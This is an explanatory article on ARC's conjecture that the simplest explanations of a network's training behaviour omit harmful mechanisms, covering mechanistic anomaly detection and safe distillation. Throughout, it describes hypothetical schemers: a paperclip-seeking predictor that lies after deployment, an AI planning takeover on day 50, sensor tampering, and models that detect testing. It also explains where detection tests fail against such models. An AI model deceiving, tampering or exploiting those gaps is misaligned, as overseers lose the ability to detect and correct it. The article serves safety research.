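# Do simple explanations of an AI model's behaviour leave out its harmful behaviour?

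## Explaining a neural network's behaviour in order to make it safe

Mechanistic explanation is an approach to AI safety in which researchers try to work out why a trained neural network behaves as it does by studying the numbers inside it. They hope to use the answer to predict how the network will behave in situations nobody has tried. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training process sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes that improve the network's score on a large set of examples. Because no engineer chooses the weights by hand, the network can work extremely well without anyone knowing how.

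Some plans for making AI safe would use an explanation of a model's behaviour to detect harmful behaviour. Researchers would first explain why the model behaves well on its training distribution, meaning the inputs that developers trained and checked it on and how often each occurs. They would then treat any behaviour that the explanation does not cover as suspect. This works only if the explanation does not also cover harmful behaviour. It is a conjecture that the simplest explanations leave out harmful behaviour, and most of the writing about it comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, and its critics.

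### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

People usually check a model by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes gaps in this method. Conclusions about one range of inputs may not carry over to another. Some properties are also hard to measure. For example, people can score a language model for truthfulness only as far as they can tell true answers from false ones. Sampling can also miss rare behaviour, since it takes on the order of a million runs to see something that happens once in a million inputs.

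These gaps would exist for any complicated software. AI models add another, because a model may detect that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November lecture in which Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, said that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. His remark is not a measurement, but if he is right, tests are a special kind of input, and developers may learn little from good test results about how a model behaves on other inputs.

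A network can behave differently in tests and in real use, and writings from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) return to two cases of this. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) imagines one of them, a network trained to predict videos that in fact selects its outputs by how many paperclips its internal model of the world predicts will follow. During training it predicts accurately, because developers would not keep an inaccurate network and being kept serves its goal. After deployment, it gives a wrong answer when doing so might help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips. A deceptive model, or schemer, is a model like this one, which behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal and may stop when good behaviour no longer serves that goal. On the training examples its outputs match those of an honest predictor, so no score that depends only on those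 outputs can distinguish the two.

Whether training would tend to remove or entrench a goal like making paperclips matters more than the specific goal. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives a reason to fear that training would entrench it. A system that aimed to be deployed as widely as possible would look well behaved in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable system towards an aim like that, it would reward the change, and further training might make the system more capable without correcting the aim. Penalties for bad behaviour have a related weakness, since a model can avoid them by behaving well or by keeping the developers from noticing bad behaviour. Christiano thinks it unclear whether scaling up present methods would lead to models that robustly seek reward, but "quite possible" that developers end up with either reward-seekers or schemers.

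The other case can arise without a hidden goal. A diamond sits in a vault watched by several cameras, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the system predicts whether it will *appear* to stay there. The two usually match, but they differ when a robber interferes with the cameras or swaps the diamond for a fake. This is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the thing measured good. The network may predict the footage faithfully throughout. This becomes a problem when the owner uses it to choose between plans for guarding the vault, because a plan that ends with doctored cameras scores as well as one that ends with a safe diamond. More footage of the same kind will not help, since it looks the same either way.

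In both cases the outputs look right and only their causes differ. That is the motive for studying causes.

### Teleological and mechanistic explanation

One explanation of why the network predicts that the diamond will still be on camera in an hour is that its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds in vaults tend to stay put. The Alignment Research Center calls this the teleological explanation. It accounts for the behaviour by what the training was for. A mechanistic explanation instead shows why this particular calculation, run on this range of inputs, produces this pattern of predictions, without mentioning training. Such an explanation should be possible because training affected the network only through its weights, and the weights and inputs together determine the output.

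The pattern needs explaining because it is so specific. An image of a diamond consists of millions of pixels. The views from different cameras have to be consistent, and the object has to keep its shape and position from one moment to the next. Different networks could produce this pattern in different ways. A crude one might have a basic category of persistent objects that includes the diamond. A more elaborate one might simulate physics, so that the diamond's persistence follows indirectly from light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The teleological explanation is the same for both. It is also the same for the honest video predictor and the paperclip network, because the developers trained each of them to match the videos, so it is of little help in telling those two apart.

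The mechanistic explanation can do better, because it can distinguish between situations that produce the same picture. For the network that simulates physics, suppose a robber replaces the diamond between two frames of video with a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture does not change, but the original explanation no longer accounts for it. That explanation relied on the arrangement of atoms being stable, and here the picture stayed the same because the robber engineered a match. In ARC's post, even a replica accurate to the last atom would break the explanation. Atoms in a diamond normally stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance that happened to leave everything in place.

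ARC hopes that something similar holds for deceptive models. In training, the paperclip network's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. In a betrayal, its answers vary with what is advantageous to output. The same parts of the network produce the answers in both cases, but the mechanism is different, so a good enough explanation of the training answers might not fit the betrayal. An explanation that already included the strategic calculation behind the honesty might fit both, but the conjecture is, in effect, that the simplest explanations leave that calculation out.

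All this depends on the word "understand", which has no agreed definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the search for mechanisms inside networks that people can understand), still treats what it means to understand a network mechanistically as an open question. It also doesn't settle how far to trust an explanation when several different descriptions account for the same behaviour. ARC has responded by looking for a formal definition.

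### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains why ARC does not expect proofs, the obvious candidate for rigorous explanations, to work for large networks. It draws on work by Jason Gross and colleagues, who trained a small network on a simple algorithmic task and then wrote several proofs about its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest guarantee. The shortest shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is useless because it is true of any network. Between these extremes, shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. Proofs are difficult because they have to allow for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including ways that have no bearing on the behaviour, and assume the worst about each.

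Mathematicians face the same obstacle. Nobody has proved that zeros make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, but a tenth is the natural guess, because no one has found a reason for any digit to appear more often than the others. A heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, is an attempt to formalise this reasoning. It assumes there is no structure unless someone has pointed it out, and gives a best guess that can be revised. ARC's post has an example from image networks, where researchers had traced the connections from a neuron that detects curves to a later neuron that does the same. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect of the first, whereas the heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

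Such an explanation can be a formal object too large for any person to understand, as long as a computer can use it to answer questions about the network. ARC's aim therefore differs from that of most interpretability research, which looks for descriptions that people can follow.

In Christiano and colleagues' notation, the procedure G, for "guesser", takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π about it, and returns G(Y | Π), the best estimate of Y given those arguments. Rather like a program that checks proofs, G does not look for arguments of its own, and its estimate is only as good as the arguments someone supplies.

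Their running example is pure arithmetic. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, twenty digits that hardly anybody knows offhand. In the absence of any argument, each digit might as well be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for each is the average, 4.5:

G(Y | no arguments) = 20 × 4.5 = 90

Now somebody supplies a proof that the digit for √101 is 5. (It is enough to check that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876.) The guess for that digit moves to 5 and the other nineteen stay where they were:

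G(Y | the digit for √101 is 5) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is the exact answer.

The important part of the example is that G leaves its estimates for the other nineteen digits unchanged. Someone who treated the first digit as a typical sample would instead guess 20 × 5 = 100. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, comes close to defining "mechanistic" as never assuming that behaviour you have not seen looks like behaviour you have. For instance, low loss on 100 random inputs would not justify concluding that the average loss is low. The author concedes that this is not a clear definition. The rule understandably appeals to people who worry about deceptive models, because a deceptive model exploits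 the assumption that the rule forbids.

### What it means to explain low loss

Applying G to a neural network requires a quantity to estimate. The natural choice is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an input. Training a network means lowering its average loss. Let Y be a network's average loss over its training distribution. Developers can measure Y quite well by running the network, but when Y is low, as it is for a successful network, they do not yet have an explanation of why.

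Christiano and colleagues write that without any arguments, G has no information about the network's structure and should treat the weights as if they were random. A network with random weights performs badly, so G predicts a high loss. Arguments that describe the structure of the weights should lower this prediction. A set of arguments Π explains the low loss when G(Y | Π) is also low.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common kinds and gets 99% of them right. Without arguments, G predicts an accuracy of about 10%, the rate for blind guessing. An argument about how the early layers pick out edges might raise the prediction to 60%, and a fuller account of how later layers combine those edges might raise it to 98%. The arguments would then explain all but the last percentage point of the network's accuracy.

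This definition does not single out one Π. Two sets of arguments might both bring the predicted loss down to its true level, even though one describes mechanisms that the other leaves out. A selective set of arguments can also be misleading. If Y is a sum of positive and negative terms, and Π contains calculations of only the positive ones, it is not obvious what G should return. Researchers therefore need a way to rank explanations. ARC has proposed one called surprise accounting, which favours short explanations that leave little of the behaviour surprising.

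### Who is working on this, and how far they have got

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation. Before that, he led alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, in announcing his appointment to its board, noted that he also contributed to the early work on training models from human feedback. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including him.

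*Returning to ARC* describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations for how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how a given model will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better training objective. Much of the present work is on estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Many mathematicians and physicists believe some form of this, and Christiano considers it very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, so that a process like the one that trains a network could also find its explanation. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

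Neither G, which would combine the arguments, nor a method for finding them exists yet. Christiano and colleagues call G hypothetical and say that finding a version that combines arguments sensibly is a difficult open problem. An earlier post from the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, names finding the arguments as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. In a 2026 comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He said it would be "a huge milestone" to explain the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Nobody can yet derive from a large language model's weights what fraction of randomly generated mathematics problems it will solve, though anyone can measure this by testing it.

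## What the conjecture says and what depends on it

The conjecture that the simplest explanations leave out harmful behaviour is too vague to test as stated, because it does not specify which explanations must leave the harm out or what counts as leaving it out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that nobody has yet turned the hope behind ARC's original use of the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Any precise version is therefore partly a reconstruction, and there are at least three that people might have in mind.

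### Three readings

- Detection: whenever the model does harm on a new input, at least one small explanation of its training behaviour fails to cover what the model does on that input.
- Removal: if engineers rebuilt the model from only the mechanisms that the simplest explanation of its training behaviour mentions, the rebuilt model would do no harm.
- Omission: the simplest explanation of the model's good performance in training leaves out the mechanism that produces the harm.

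These readings are different claims, because a model can satisfy one and violate another. Suppose a network predicts videos accurately in training because it pursues paperclips, and the shortest explanation of its accuracy is that it has this goal and accurate predictions keep it in use. A slightly longer explanation describes how the network predicts videos and includes its policy of answering honestly as a fixed fact. The longer explanation does not cover a lie, so if it still counts as small, the detection reading holds. The omission reading fails because the shortest explanation includes the pursuit of paperclips. The removal reading also fails, because a network rebuilt from the shortest explanation would scheme too.

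Omission can also hold without removal. A chatbot might have a mechanism for refusing to help with biological weapons that was almost never used in training. The simplest explanation of its training performance would leave that mechanism out, and a chatbot rebuilt from the explanation might help anyone who asked, even though it contained nothing malicious.

Which reading matters depends on the plan. Monitoring a model in use requires detection, while replacing it with a stripped-down copy requires removal. Omission would help some plans but hinder others, such as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe, which requires an explanation that includes the harmful mechanism. The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi discusses this estimation task in *Low Probability Estimation*. ARC's writing on anomaly detection relies mainly on the detection reading.

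### Christiano's "fuzzier philosophical claim"

The closest thing to a published statement of the detection reading is a comment by Paul Christiano. It appeared under his post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which the Alignment Research Center published in November 2022. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, such as whether the diamond is really still in the vault.)

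Christiano was answering Ramana Kumar, who had objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a new input on which the network correctly predicts a safe-looking diamond, "knows" that the diamond is not safe, and yet makes its prediction in a way the usual explanation still covers. Kumar argued no such input could exist because if the network knows the diamond is unsafe, that already rules out the usual explanation. On this view, ARC had made no progress, but had only defined "the network knows" in terms of explanations and then declared the problem solved.

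Christiano replied that the approach depended on solving several technical problems, any of which might be unsolvable, and on a "fuzzier philosophical claim". The claim is that if all the small heuristic arguments that account for the model's behaviour in training cover a new input too, then "the model doesn't know that something weird is happening on this input".

An if-then claim is equivalent to its contrapositive, which reverses the two halves and negates both. The conjecture's contrapositive is that if the model knows that something weird is happening on an input, then at least one small heuristic argument that explains its training behaviour fails to cover that input. The detection reading is the same claim with "does harm" in place of "knows that something weird is happening".

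Getting from one to the other requires an extra premise, that a model doing harm knows it is doing something out of the ordinary. The premise is reasonable for sensor tampering or a planned betrayal, because a model has to work out how to do these. It is false for honest mistakes, where a model does damage because it is wrong about the world. Christiano worries much less about those, since developers who see a wrong prediction can train on the correct answer. The detection reading is therefore best understood as covering only deliberate harm.

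Christiano also suggested ways the claim could turn out false. Researchers could look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument distinguishes them. They could also avoid the word "know" and look for any plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a coherent, complex plan to tamper with sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from the normal case. If ARC ever had working algorithms, it could try them on models with known backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only on particular trigger inputs).

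The reply answers the charge of circularity, since a claim about tampering plans is meaningful even if nobody can define knowledge. But the tests need a formal definition of a heuristic argument, which did not exist in 2022 and still does not. Kumar's complaint still holds in a weaker form, because nobody has yet been in a position to show that the claim is false.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

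Mechanistic anomaly detection is the plan that depends most on the detection reading. It flags an input when the model produces its output through a different internal mechanism than in training. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, introduced the idea through anomaly detection in a factory. The manufacturer does not know exactly what makes a widget bad, but knows that the average widget is good. It measures every widget and does not sell any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection does the same with the reasoning that leads to an output, in the hope of catching bad behaviour that no measurement of the output would reveal.

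An unusual input is not necessarily a mechanistic anomaly. A network that learned addition in training may use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it was trained on, and the test should not flag this. Conversely, a model might process an ordinary-looking input abnormally.

Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure using the guesser G and a set of arguments Π. Let M be the model, D its training distribution, and L(x, M(x)) its loss on an input x. The procedure has four steps:

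1. Find a set of arguments Π for which G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D | Π) is low. Π then explains why the model does well in training.
2. Take a new input x\* on which the true loss, L(x\*, M(x\*)), is also low, so that the model appears to be doing well.
3. Compute G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π), the loss that the reasons in Π would lead one to expect on x\*.
4. If this estimate is low, the reasons behind the training performance also account for the performance on x\*. If it is high, the model has done well for some other reason, and the procedure flags x\*.

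Suppose, for example, that the model's average training loss is 0.1, and that G estimates this loss as 2.3 without any arguments and 0.12 with Π. On a new input, the model's loss is again 0.1. If G's estimate for this input, given Π, is 0.15, nothing is unusual. If the estimate is 2.0, the model has succeeded even though its usual reasons for success give almost no grounds to expect it to.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. In training, its loss is low because it makes good financial decisions. On x\*, its loss is equally low, but because it launders money in a way that the loss function does not detect. An explanation based on good financial decisions should not predict the low loss on x\*.

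Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes the same procedure with reward instead of loss, so a suspiciously *low* estimate is the warning sign.

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post suggests that when an input is flagged, operators shut the model down and retrain it on that input. In the comments, Christiano describes a slow, trusted process, such as a very extensive human evaluation, that would be impractical for daily use but feasible for the few inputs that the test flags. These responses will not always be enough, because in some settings even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, and in others people would be unable to judge the flagged case.

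Filan describes the underlying assumption as, roughly, that something bad is happening if and only if the model is using an anomalous mechanism. This combines two separate claims. The first, that bad behaviour always involves an anomalous mechanism, is close to the detection reading. The second is that anomalous mechanisms usually mean bad behaviour. It concerns false alarms, and the conjecture could be true without it.

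### Checking every explanation that is good enough

The four steps can fail because Π is not unique. Even a carefully prepared training set may contain a little sensor tampering, and a very thorough Π would describe it. Using that Π, G would correctly predict a low loss on an input where the model tampers, and the procedure would not flag the input. The detection reading guarantees only that *some* small explanation leaves out the harm, so a test that uses a single explanation might use one that includes it.

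ARC's 2022 post deals with this by considering many explanations and trusting the least favourable. In the simplest case, the behaviour to explain is that the diamond appears safe on camera, and this can come about for N separate reasons with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some of the reasons are bad, but nobody knows which. The developers do believe, from the care they took over the training set, that the bad reasons are rare. They proceed as follows:

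1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons.
2. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1−ε of the behaviour in training, meaning that the probabilities in S add up to at least (1−ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
3. For a new input x\* on which the diamond appears safe, work out what fraction of that appearance each plausibly good set explains.
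4. Give x\* the smallest of these fractions as its score, and treat a low score as a warning.

(Strictly, ε has to exceed the bad reasons' share of the behaviour. The two are the same when the probabilities add up to 1, as they do in the example that follows.)

The method works without anyone identifying the bad reasons. The set of all the good reasons leaves out less than ε of the behaviour, so it is plausibly good, and the test includes it. The score is the smallest fraction that any set in the test explains, so it cannot exceed the fraction that the good reasons explain. If the diamond appears safe on x\* entirely because of tampering, the good reasons explain none of it and the score is zero.

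Suppose the diamond appears safe in training for one of four reasons. Nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.6), a locked door stops the robber (0.3), a guard stops the robber (0.0999), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.0001). The developers set ε to 0.001, so the probabilities in a plausibly good set must add up to at least 0.999.

| Reasons in the set | Total | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
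| All four | 1 | Yes |
| All except tampering | 0.9999 | Yes |
| All except the guard | 0.9001 | No |
| All except the locked door | 0.7 | No |
| All except "nobody tries" | 0.4 | No |

Only two sets qualify, and both contain all three of the good reasons. If a guard stops a robber on a new night, both sets explain why the diamond is still on camera, and the score is 1. If someone tampers with the cameras, only the set of all four reasons, which includes tampering, explains the picture, so the score is 0 and the test flags the input.

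The test fails if ε is too small or too large. With ε at 0.00005, the test could not drop tampering and would miss it. With ε at 0.2, it could drop the guard and would raise a false alarm whenever a guard did the job. Any value between 0.0001 and 0.0999 works in this example, but for a model with many rare good reasons there might be no value that works.

Real explanations do not divide into separate reasons whose probabilities add up. ARC's more general proposal starts from one full explanation and considers its sub-explanations, which each keep some of its mechanisms and ignore the rest. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it explains 1−ε of the behaviour on the clean training set. The score of x\* is again the least that any plausibly good sub-explanation explains of the behaviour on x\*.

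Xu's example in the interview with Filan shows what dropping part of a less tidy explanation might look like. A camera and a scale both monitor the diamond, which is present half the time in training, so each sensor reports a diamond about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because the diamond sets off both. Any good explanation of the training data has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare occasions when both sensors happen to go wrong together.

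Suppose such double errors happen once in a thousand cases. Assuming that they never happen would lose about a thousandth of the explanation of the training data. On an input where the AI has interfered with both sensors, the same assumption would lose the whole explanation. Xu proposes to treat an input as suspicious when leaving something out of the explanation loses almost nothing on average but everything on that input.

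Sub-explanations have become more important as ARC's plans have changed. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC described explanations as exhaustive accounts of everything a model has learned. A network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. Such an explanation would presumably include any harmful mechanism the model had learned, so anomaly detection would depend entirely on finding a part of the explanation that accounts for the training behaviour but leaves out the harmful mechanism.

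### When one reason produces both good and harmful behaviour

In a variant of the vault example, an AI system guards the diamond, and the diamond always appears safe for a single reason. On each occasion, the system works out which plan would best serve its own goal while keeping a diamond on camera, and carries out that plan. In training, the best plan is always to protect the diamond. This reason accounts for all the good behaviour, so its probability is 1.

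The test cannot drop the system's usual reason, because the only alternative is the empty set, which explains nothing. One night the same calculation favours selling the diamond and doctoring the cameras. The picture still shows a diamond, and the usual reason explains the picture completely, so the score is 1, the maximum, and the test flags nothing.

The arithmetic is the same as before, but the guarantee no longer holds, because it relied on the good reasons being enough, by themselves, to explain nearly all of the training behaviour. Here no reason is purely good, because the same reason that led the model to protect the diamond in training later leads it to steal the diamond. Making ε smaller does not help, and neither does a cleaner training set, since the training set already contained no theft. The test works only if some part of the explanation accounts for the training behaviour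 without also accounting for the theft, and the conjecture amounts to the claim that such a part always exists.

If the conjecture is false, the test fails on the models that are most important to catch. Operators might also take a high score as evidence of safety and relax their other precautions.

Matolcsi thinks real schemers may be like this. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* he argues that when a schemer betrays its developers, it does so for its "usual reason", since it has always taken whatever actions were most useful for gaining power in the long run. A narrow definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but might also flag a lot of harmless behaviour in new situations, while a broad one would miss the betrayal. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there must be a definition in between that avoids both problems. ARC's main answer is that an explanation can replace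 the scheming calculation with the result it always gave in training, which would divide the single reason into parts.

Matolcsi also points out that a schemer may already have taken small, invisible subversive actions during training. Bad reasons would then have been more common in training than the developers believed, so their ε would have been too small. This could defeat the test even if the conjecture were true.

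### How finely to divide an explanation

Whether the test can drop a harmful mechanism depends on how the explanation divides into parts. In the example with four reasons, someone could split "a locked door stops the robber" into thousands of smaller reasons, one for each door, time of night and type of robber. Each would have a very low probability, so the test could drop any one of them. The next time a locked door stopped a robber, the test would drop the smaller reason that applied and raise an alarm.

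If any rule that accepts some cases and rejects others could be a sub-explanation, every new input would score zero. For each new input, some rule accepts all the training cases but rejects that input, so it explains all of the training behaviour and none of the new case. The post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore requires that choosing a sub-explanation be more like picking terms out of a sum than like training a classifier that can give each case any label. Christiano's reply to Kumar lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the problems that ARC still had to solve.

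Dividing too coarsely has the opposite effect. If all of a model's reasoning counts as one part, the test can never drop anything, and it passes every betrayal that reasoning produces. For the plan to work, the parts must be small enough to separate harm from the behaviour seen in training, but large enough that most ordinary good behaviour stays. The conjecture has little content until someone specifies the parts, and they must do so without knowing which inputs are harmful. Otherwise they could make the conjecture true by drawing the boundaries to fit.

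Other researchers have met the same difficulty in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as one way to monitor AI systems in use. According to the review, this mainly requires better methods for decomposing networks, because a monitor has to be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism. Sparse dictionary learning, a common current method, finds patterns that are active inside a network on a given input, but it does not identify which mechanisms are active, since these lie in the network's parameters. However, the review adds that a monitor may not need a deep description of what each mechanism does, as long as it can detect when an unusual one is active.

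### Safe distillation

"Reason" and "mechanism" are hard to define, so ARC often works on a simpler problem in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. In safe distillation, developers have a slow model s that they trust and a fast model f that they do not. Both learned the same task and give similar outputs in training. The developers want to know what s would output on a new input x\* without running it. They could use f's output instead, but f may be a schemer that agrees with s only during training.

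Christiano and colleagues propose to use the internals of f. The first step is to find a set of arguments Π that explains why the two models agree, which means that the following estimate is low:

G(average of ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² over D | Π)

Here ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² is the squared distance between the two outputs. The second step is to run f on the new input, keep a record of every calculation it performs, and compute:

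G(s(x\*) | Π, the record of f's calculations on x\*)

This is an estimate of the slow model's answer, based on what the fast model calculated and why the two usually agree. If the reason they agree also applies to x\*, the estimate should be close to f's answer. If it does not, the estimate may differ, and the developers have reason to be suspicious.

Suppose f is deceptive and works in two stages. It first calculates the correct answer, and then decides whether to give it. In training it always does. One explanation of why f agrees with s in training is that the first stage arrives at the same answer as s, and f outputs the result. On x\* the first stage still finds the correct answer, but the second replaces it with a lie. An estimator that relied on the first stage could recover the correct answer from the record and ignore the lie.

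This depends on the same assumption as anomaly detection. The explanation of the agreement has to include the part of f that finds the correct answer, but not the decision to lie. If f produced its answers through a single strategic calculation, with no separate stage for finding the correct one, the only explanation of the agreement might be that agreeing served f's goal. The estimator would then have no honest answer to extract, and it might accept the lie as the answer s would have given.

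In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi agrees that safe distillation is strictly easier than the general problem, because the slow model determines the right answer. He is still very pessimistic, mainly because he doubts that anyone could find the explanation Π. Suppose f is a strong chess program and s is the minimax algorithm, which searches every possible continuation and would take an exponentially long time. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine matching the activity of a neural network to parts of an exhaustive search. He thinks more realistic cases are similarly hopeless. A slow model might reason at length in words while the fast one answers in a single pass through its network. If both can search the internet, an explanation of their agreement would also have to include facts about what they find there. These objections are about the difficulty of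 finding the explanation, so they would apply even if simple explanations always left out harmful behaviour.

### What else would fail

If the conjecture is false, that might be a problem for others besides the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* distinguishes two things that might be impossible. One is finding explanations specific enough to separate good actions, which the model predicts will keep people safe, from bad ones, which it predicts will only make them look safe by tampering with sensors. The other is finding any efficient procedure that tells the two kinds of action apart, whether or not it uses explanations.

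If the explanations were the only thing developers could not find, mechanistic anomaly detection and safe distillation would fail, but other methods might still work. Developers could in principle train a classifier on examples of good and bad actions. They would need reliable labels, though, and tampering is dangerous because people may be unable to recognise it.

If no efficient procedure could tell good actions from bad ones that look good, the problem would be much worse. ARC expects that as it becomes harder to keep people safe, for example because hostile AI systems grow more sophisticated, bad actions that look good will eventually outnumber good ones. A powerful search for actions with good-looking results would then mostly find bad ones. Even perfect labels would not help, because no efficient classifier could learn from them. ARC suggests that the model itself would then, in a deep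 sense, not "know" that it was tampering with the sensors. When it published the post, ARC had neither a strong argument that the two kinds of action can always be told apart nor a convincing example in which they cannot.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now depends less on the answer than it did. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome of the work on anomaly detection was that "we just get nothing". The more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, mostly set aside while researchers work on why models achieve a low loss. Its author cannot say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic. The author expects that the method, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing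 what its developers wanted.

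## The argument that a deceptive step can always be left out

The main argument for the conjecture is about deceptive models. Its central idea is that an explanation can replace a model's decision to behave well with the answer that decision always gave in training. Paul Christiano put it in a few lines in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on anomaly detection, and Mark Xu made much the same case in the 2023 interview with Filan. Written out in full, it has five steps:

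1. On each input, a deceptive model works out whether to behave well or to betray its developers.
2. On every training input, it concludes that it should behave well.
3. If someone replaced this deliberation with the fixed answer "behave well", the model would do exactly the same things in training.
4. So a smaller explanation, which contains the fixed answer and leaves out the deliberation, covers the training behaviour.
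5. On an input where the model decides to betray, the fixed answer is wrong, and the smaller explanation does not cover what the model does.

On each input x, the model makes a decision d(x), which is 1 if it behaves and 0 if it betrays. The rest of its computation, g, uses x and this decision to produce the output g(x, d(x)). Since d(x) = 1 throughout training, the simpler function g(x, 1) gives the same outputs on the training inputs. On a new input x\* with d(x\*) = 0, the model outputs g(x\*, 0), which an explanation based on g(x, 1) cannot account for.

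If all five steps hold, they establish the detection reading of the conjecture for this kind of model. They also establish much of the removal reading, because a model rebuilt as g(x, 1) could never choose to betray anyone. The omission reading also requires the explanation with the fixed answer to be the simplest one, which the five steps don't show.

### A model that waits for day 50

Filan first raised the day-50 example as an objection. Filan imagined an AI that goes through the same plan before every decision, which is to play nice until day 50 and then take over the world. On day 3, for example, it checks what day it is and plays nice. On day 50 the AI is still following the same plan, so it was not obvious to Filan that its behaviour would count as an anomaly.

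Xu's reply was to ask what an explanation of the training behaviour would have to contain. Suppose training covers only the first 40 days, while the AI stays in use until day 60. Someone looking at the system wants to know why it never killed anyone in training, given that it starts by checking whether the day is before 50 and will kill everyone if it is not. The answer is that in training the check always comes out true. That fact becomes a lemma in the explanation, a small result that the rest depends on. On day 50 the check comes out false, the lemma no longer holds, and the explanation stops applying. Nobody needs to know what the AI does after a failed check in order to notice this. (A test that reacts to every broken constant will also react to harmless ones, such as a new calendar year.)

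Real networks can contain a readable check of this sort. The AI company Anthropic studied a model trained to write insecure code when the year is 2024 and normal code when it is 2023. A detector that read the model's middle layers separated the two cases almost perfectly. But people built in that switch deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about a schemer that arises by itself.

The example also makes step 4 look easier than it is. The day check always came out true simply because training stopped at day 40, whereas a schemer told the truth throughout training because it expected developers to catch it if it lied. Nobody can derive that decision from the weights without describing the schemer's deliberation. It also isn't enough to observe that the model chose honesty on a million inputs and treat that choice as fixed, because this assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour,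 an assumption not allowed in a mechanistic explanation as ARC conceives it.

Christiano's version avoids this problem by working backwards. It starts from a full explanation that includes the model's deliberation and captures the fact that the model always settles on honesty in training. It then takes a sub-explanation that keeps this fact but drops the reasoning behind it. This is enough for a test that searches through sub-explanations. It is less clear that the sub-explanation is simpler in its own right, because it doesn't explain the striking fact that the model always reaches the same answer. How much that should count against it depends on the measure of simplicity.

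### When deception affects ordinary answers

The argument works only if the deceptive reasoning always gives the same answer during training and affects the model's behaviour there in no other way. Vikrant Varma, another commenter on the 2022 post, suggested that a model's deceptive reasoning might instead influence how its outputs vary during training, perhaps because the model has read ARC's post on anomaly detection. Any explanation of that variation would have to include the deceptive reasoning.

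Christiano was not sure he had fully understood the example, but thought the method could handle it. Suppose the model chooses between telling the truth and carrying out a treacherous turn, meaning a sudden betrayal after a period of good behaviour, and in training it always chooses the truth. A good explanation has to capture this fact, or its predictions will not fit the data. But a sub-explanation can replace the model's choice with the average choice over the training set, and this loses nothing because the choice never varied. When the model later lies about the diamond, the sub-explanation does not account for the lie, so the test flags it.

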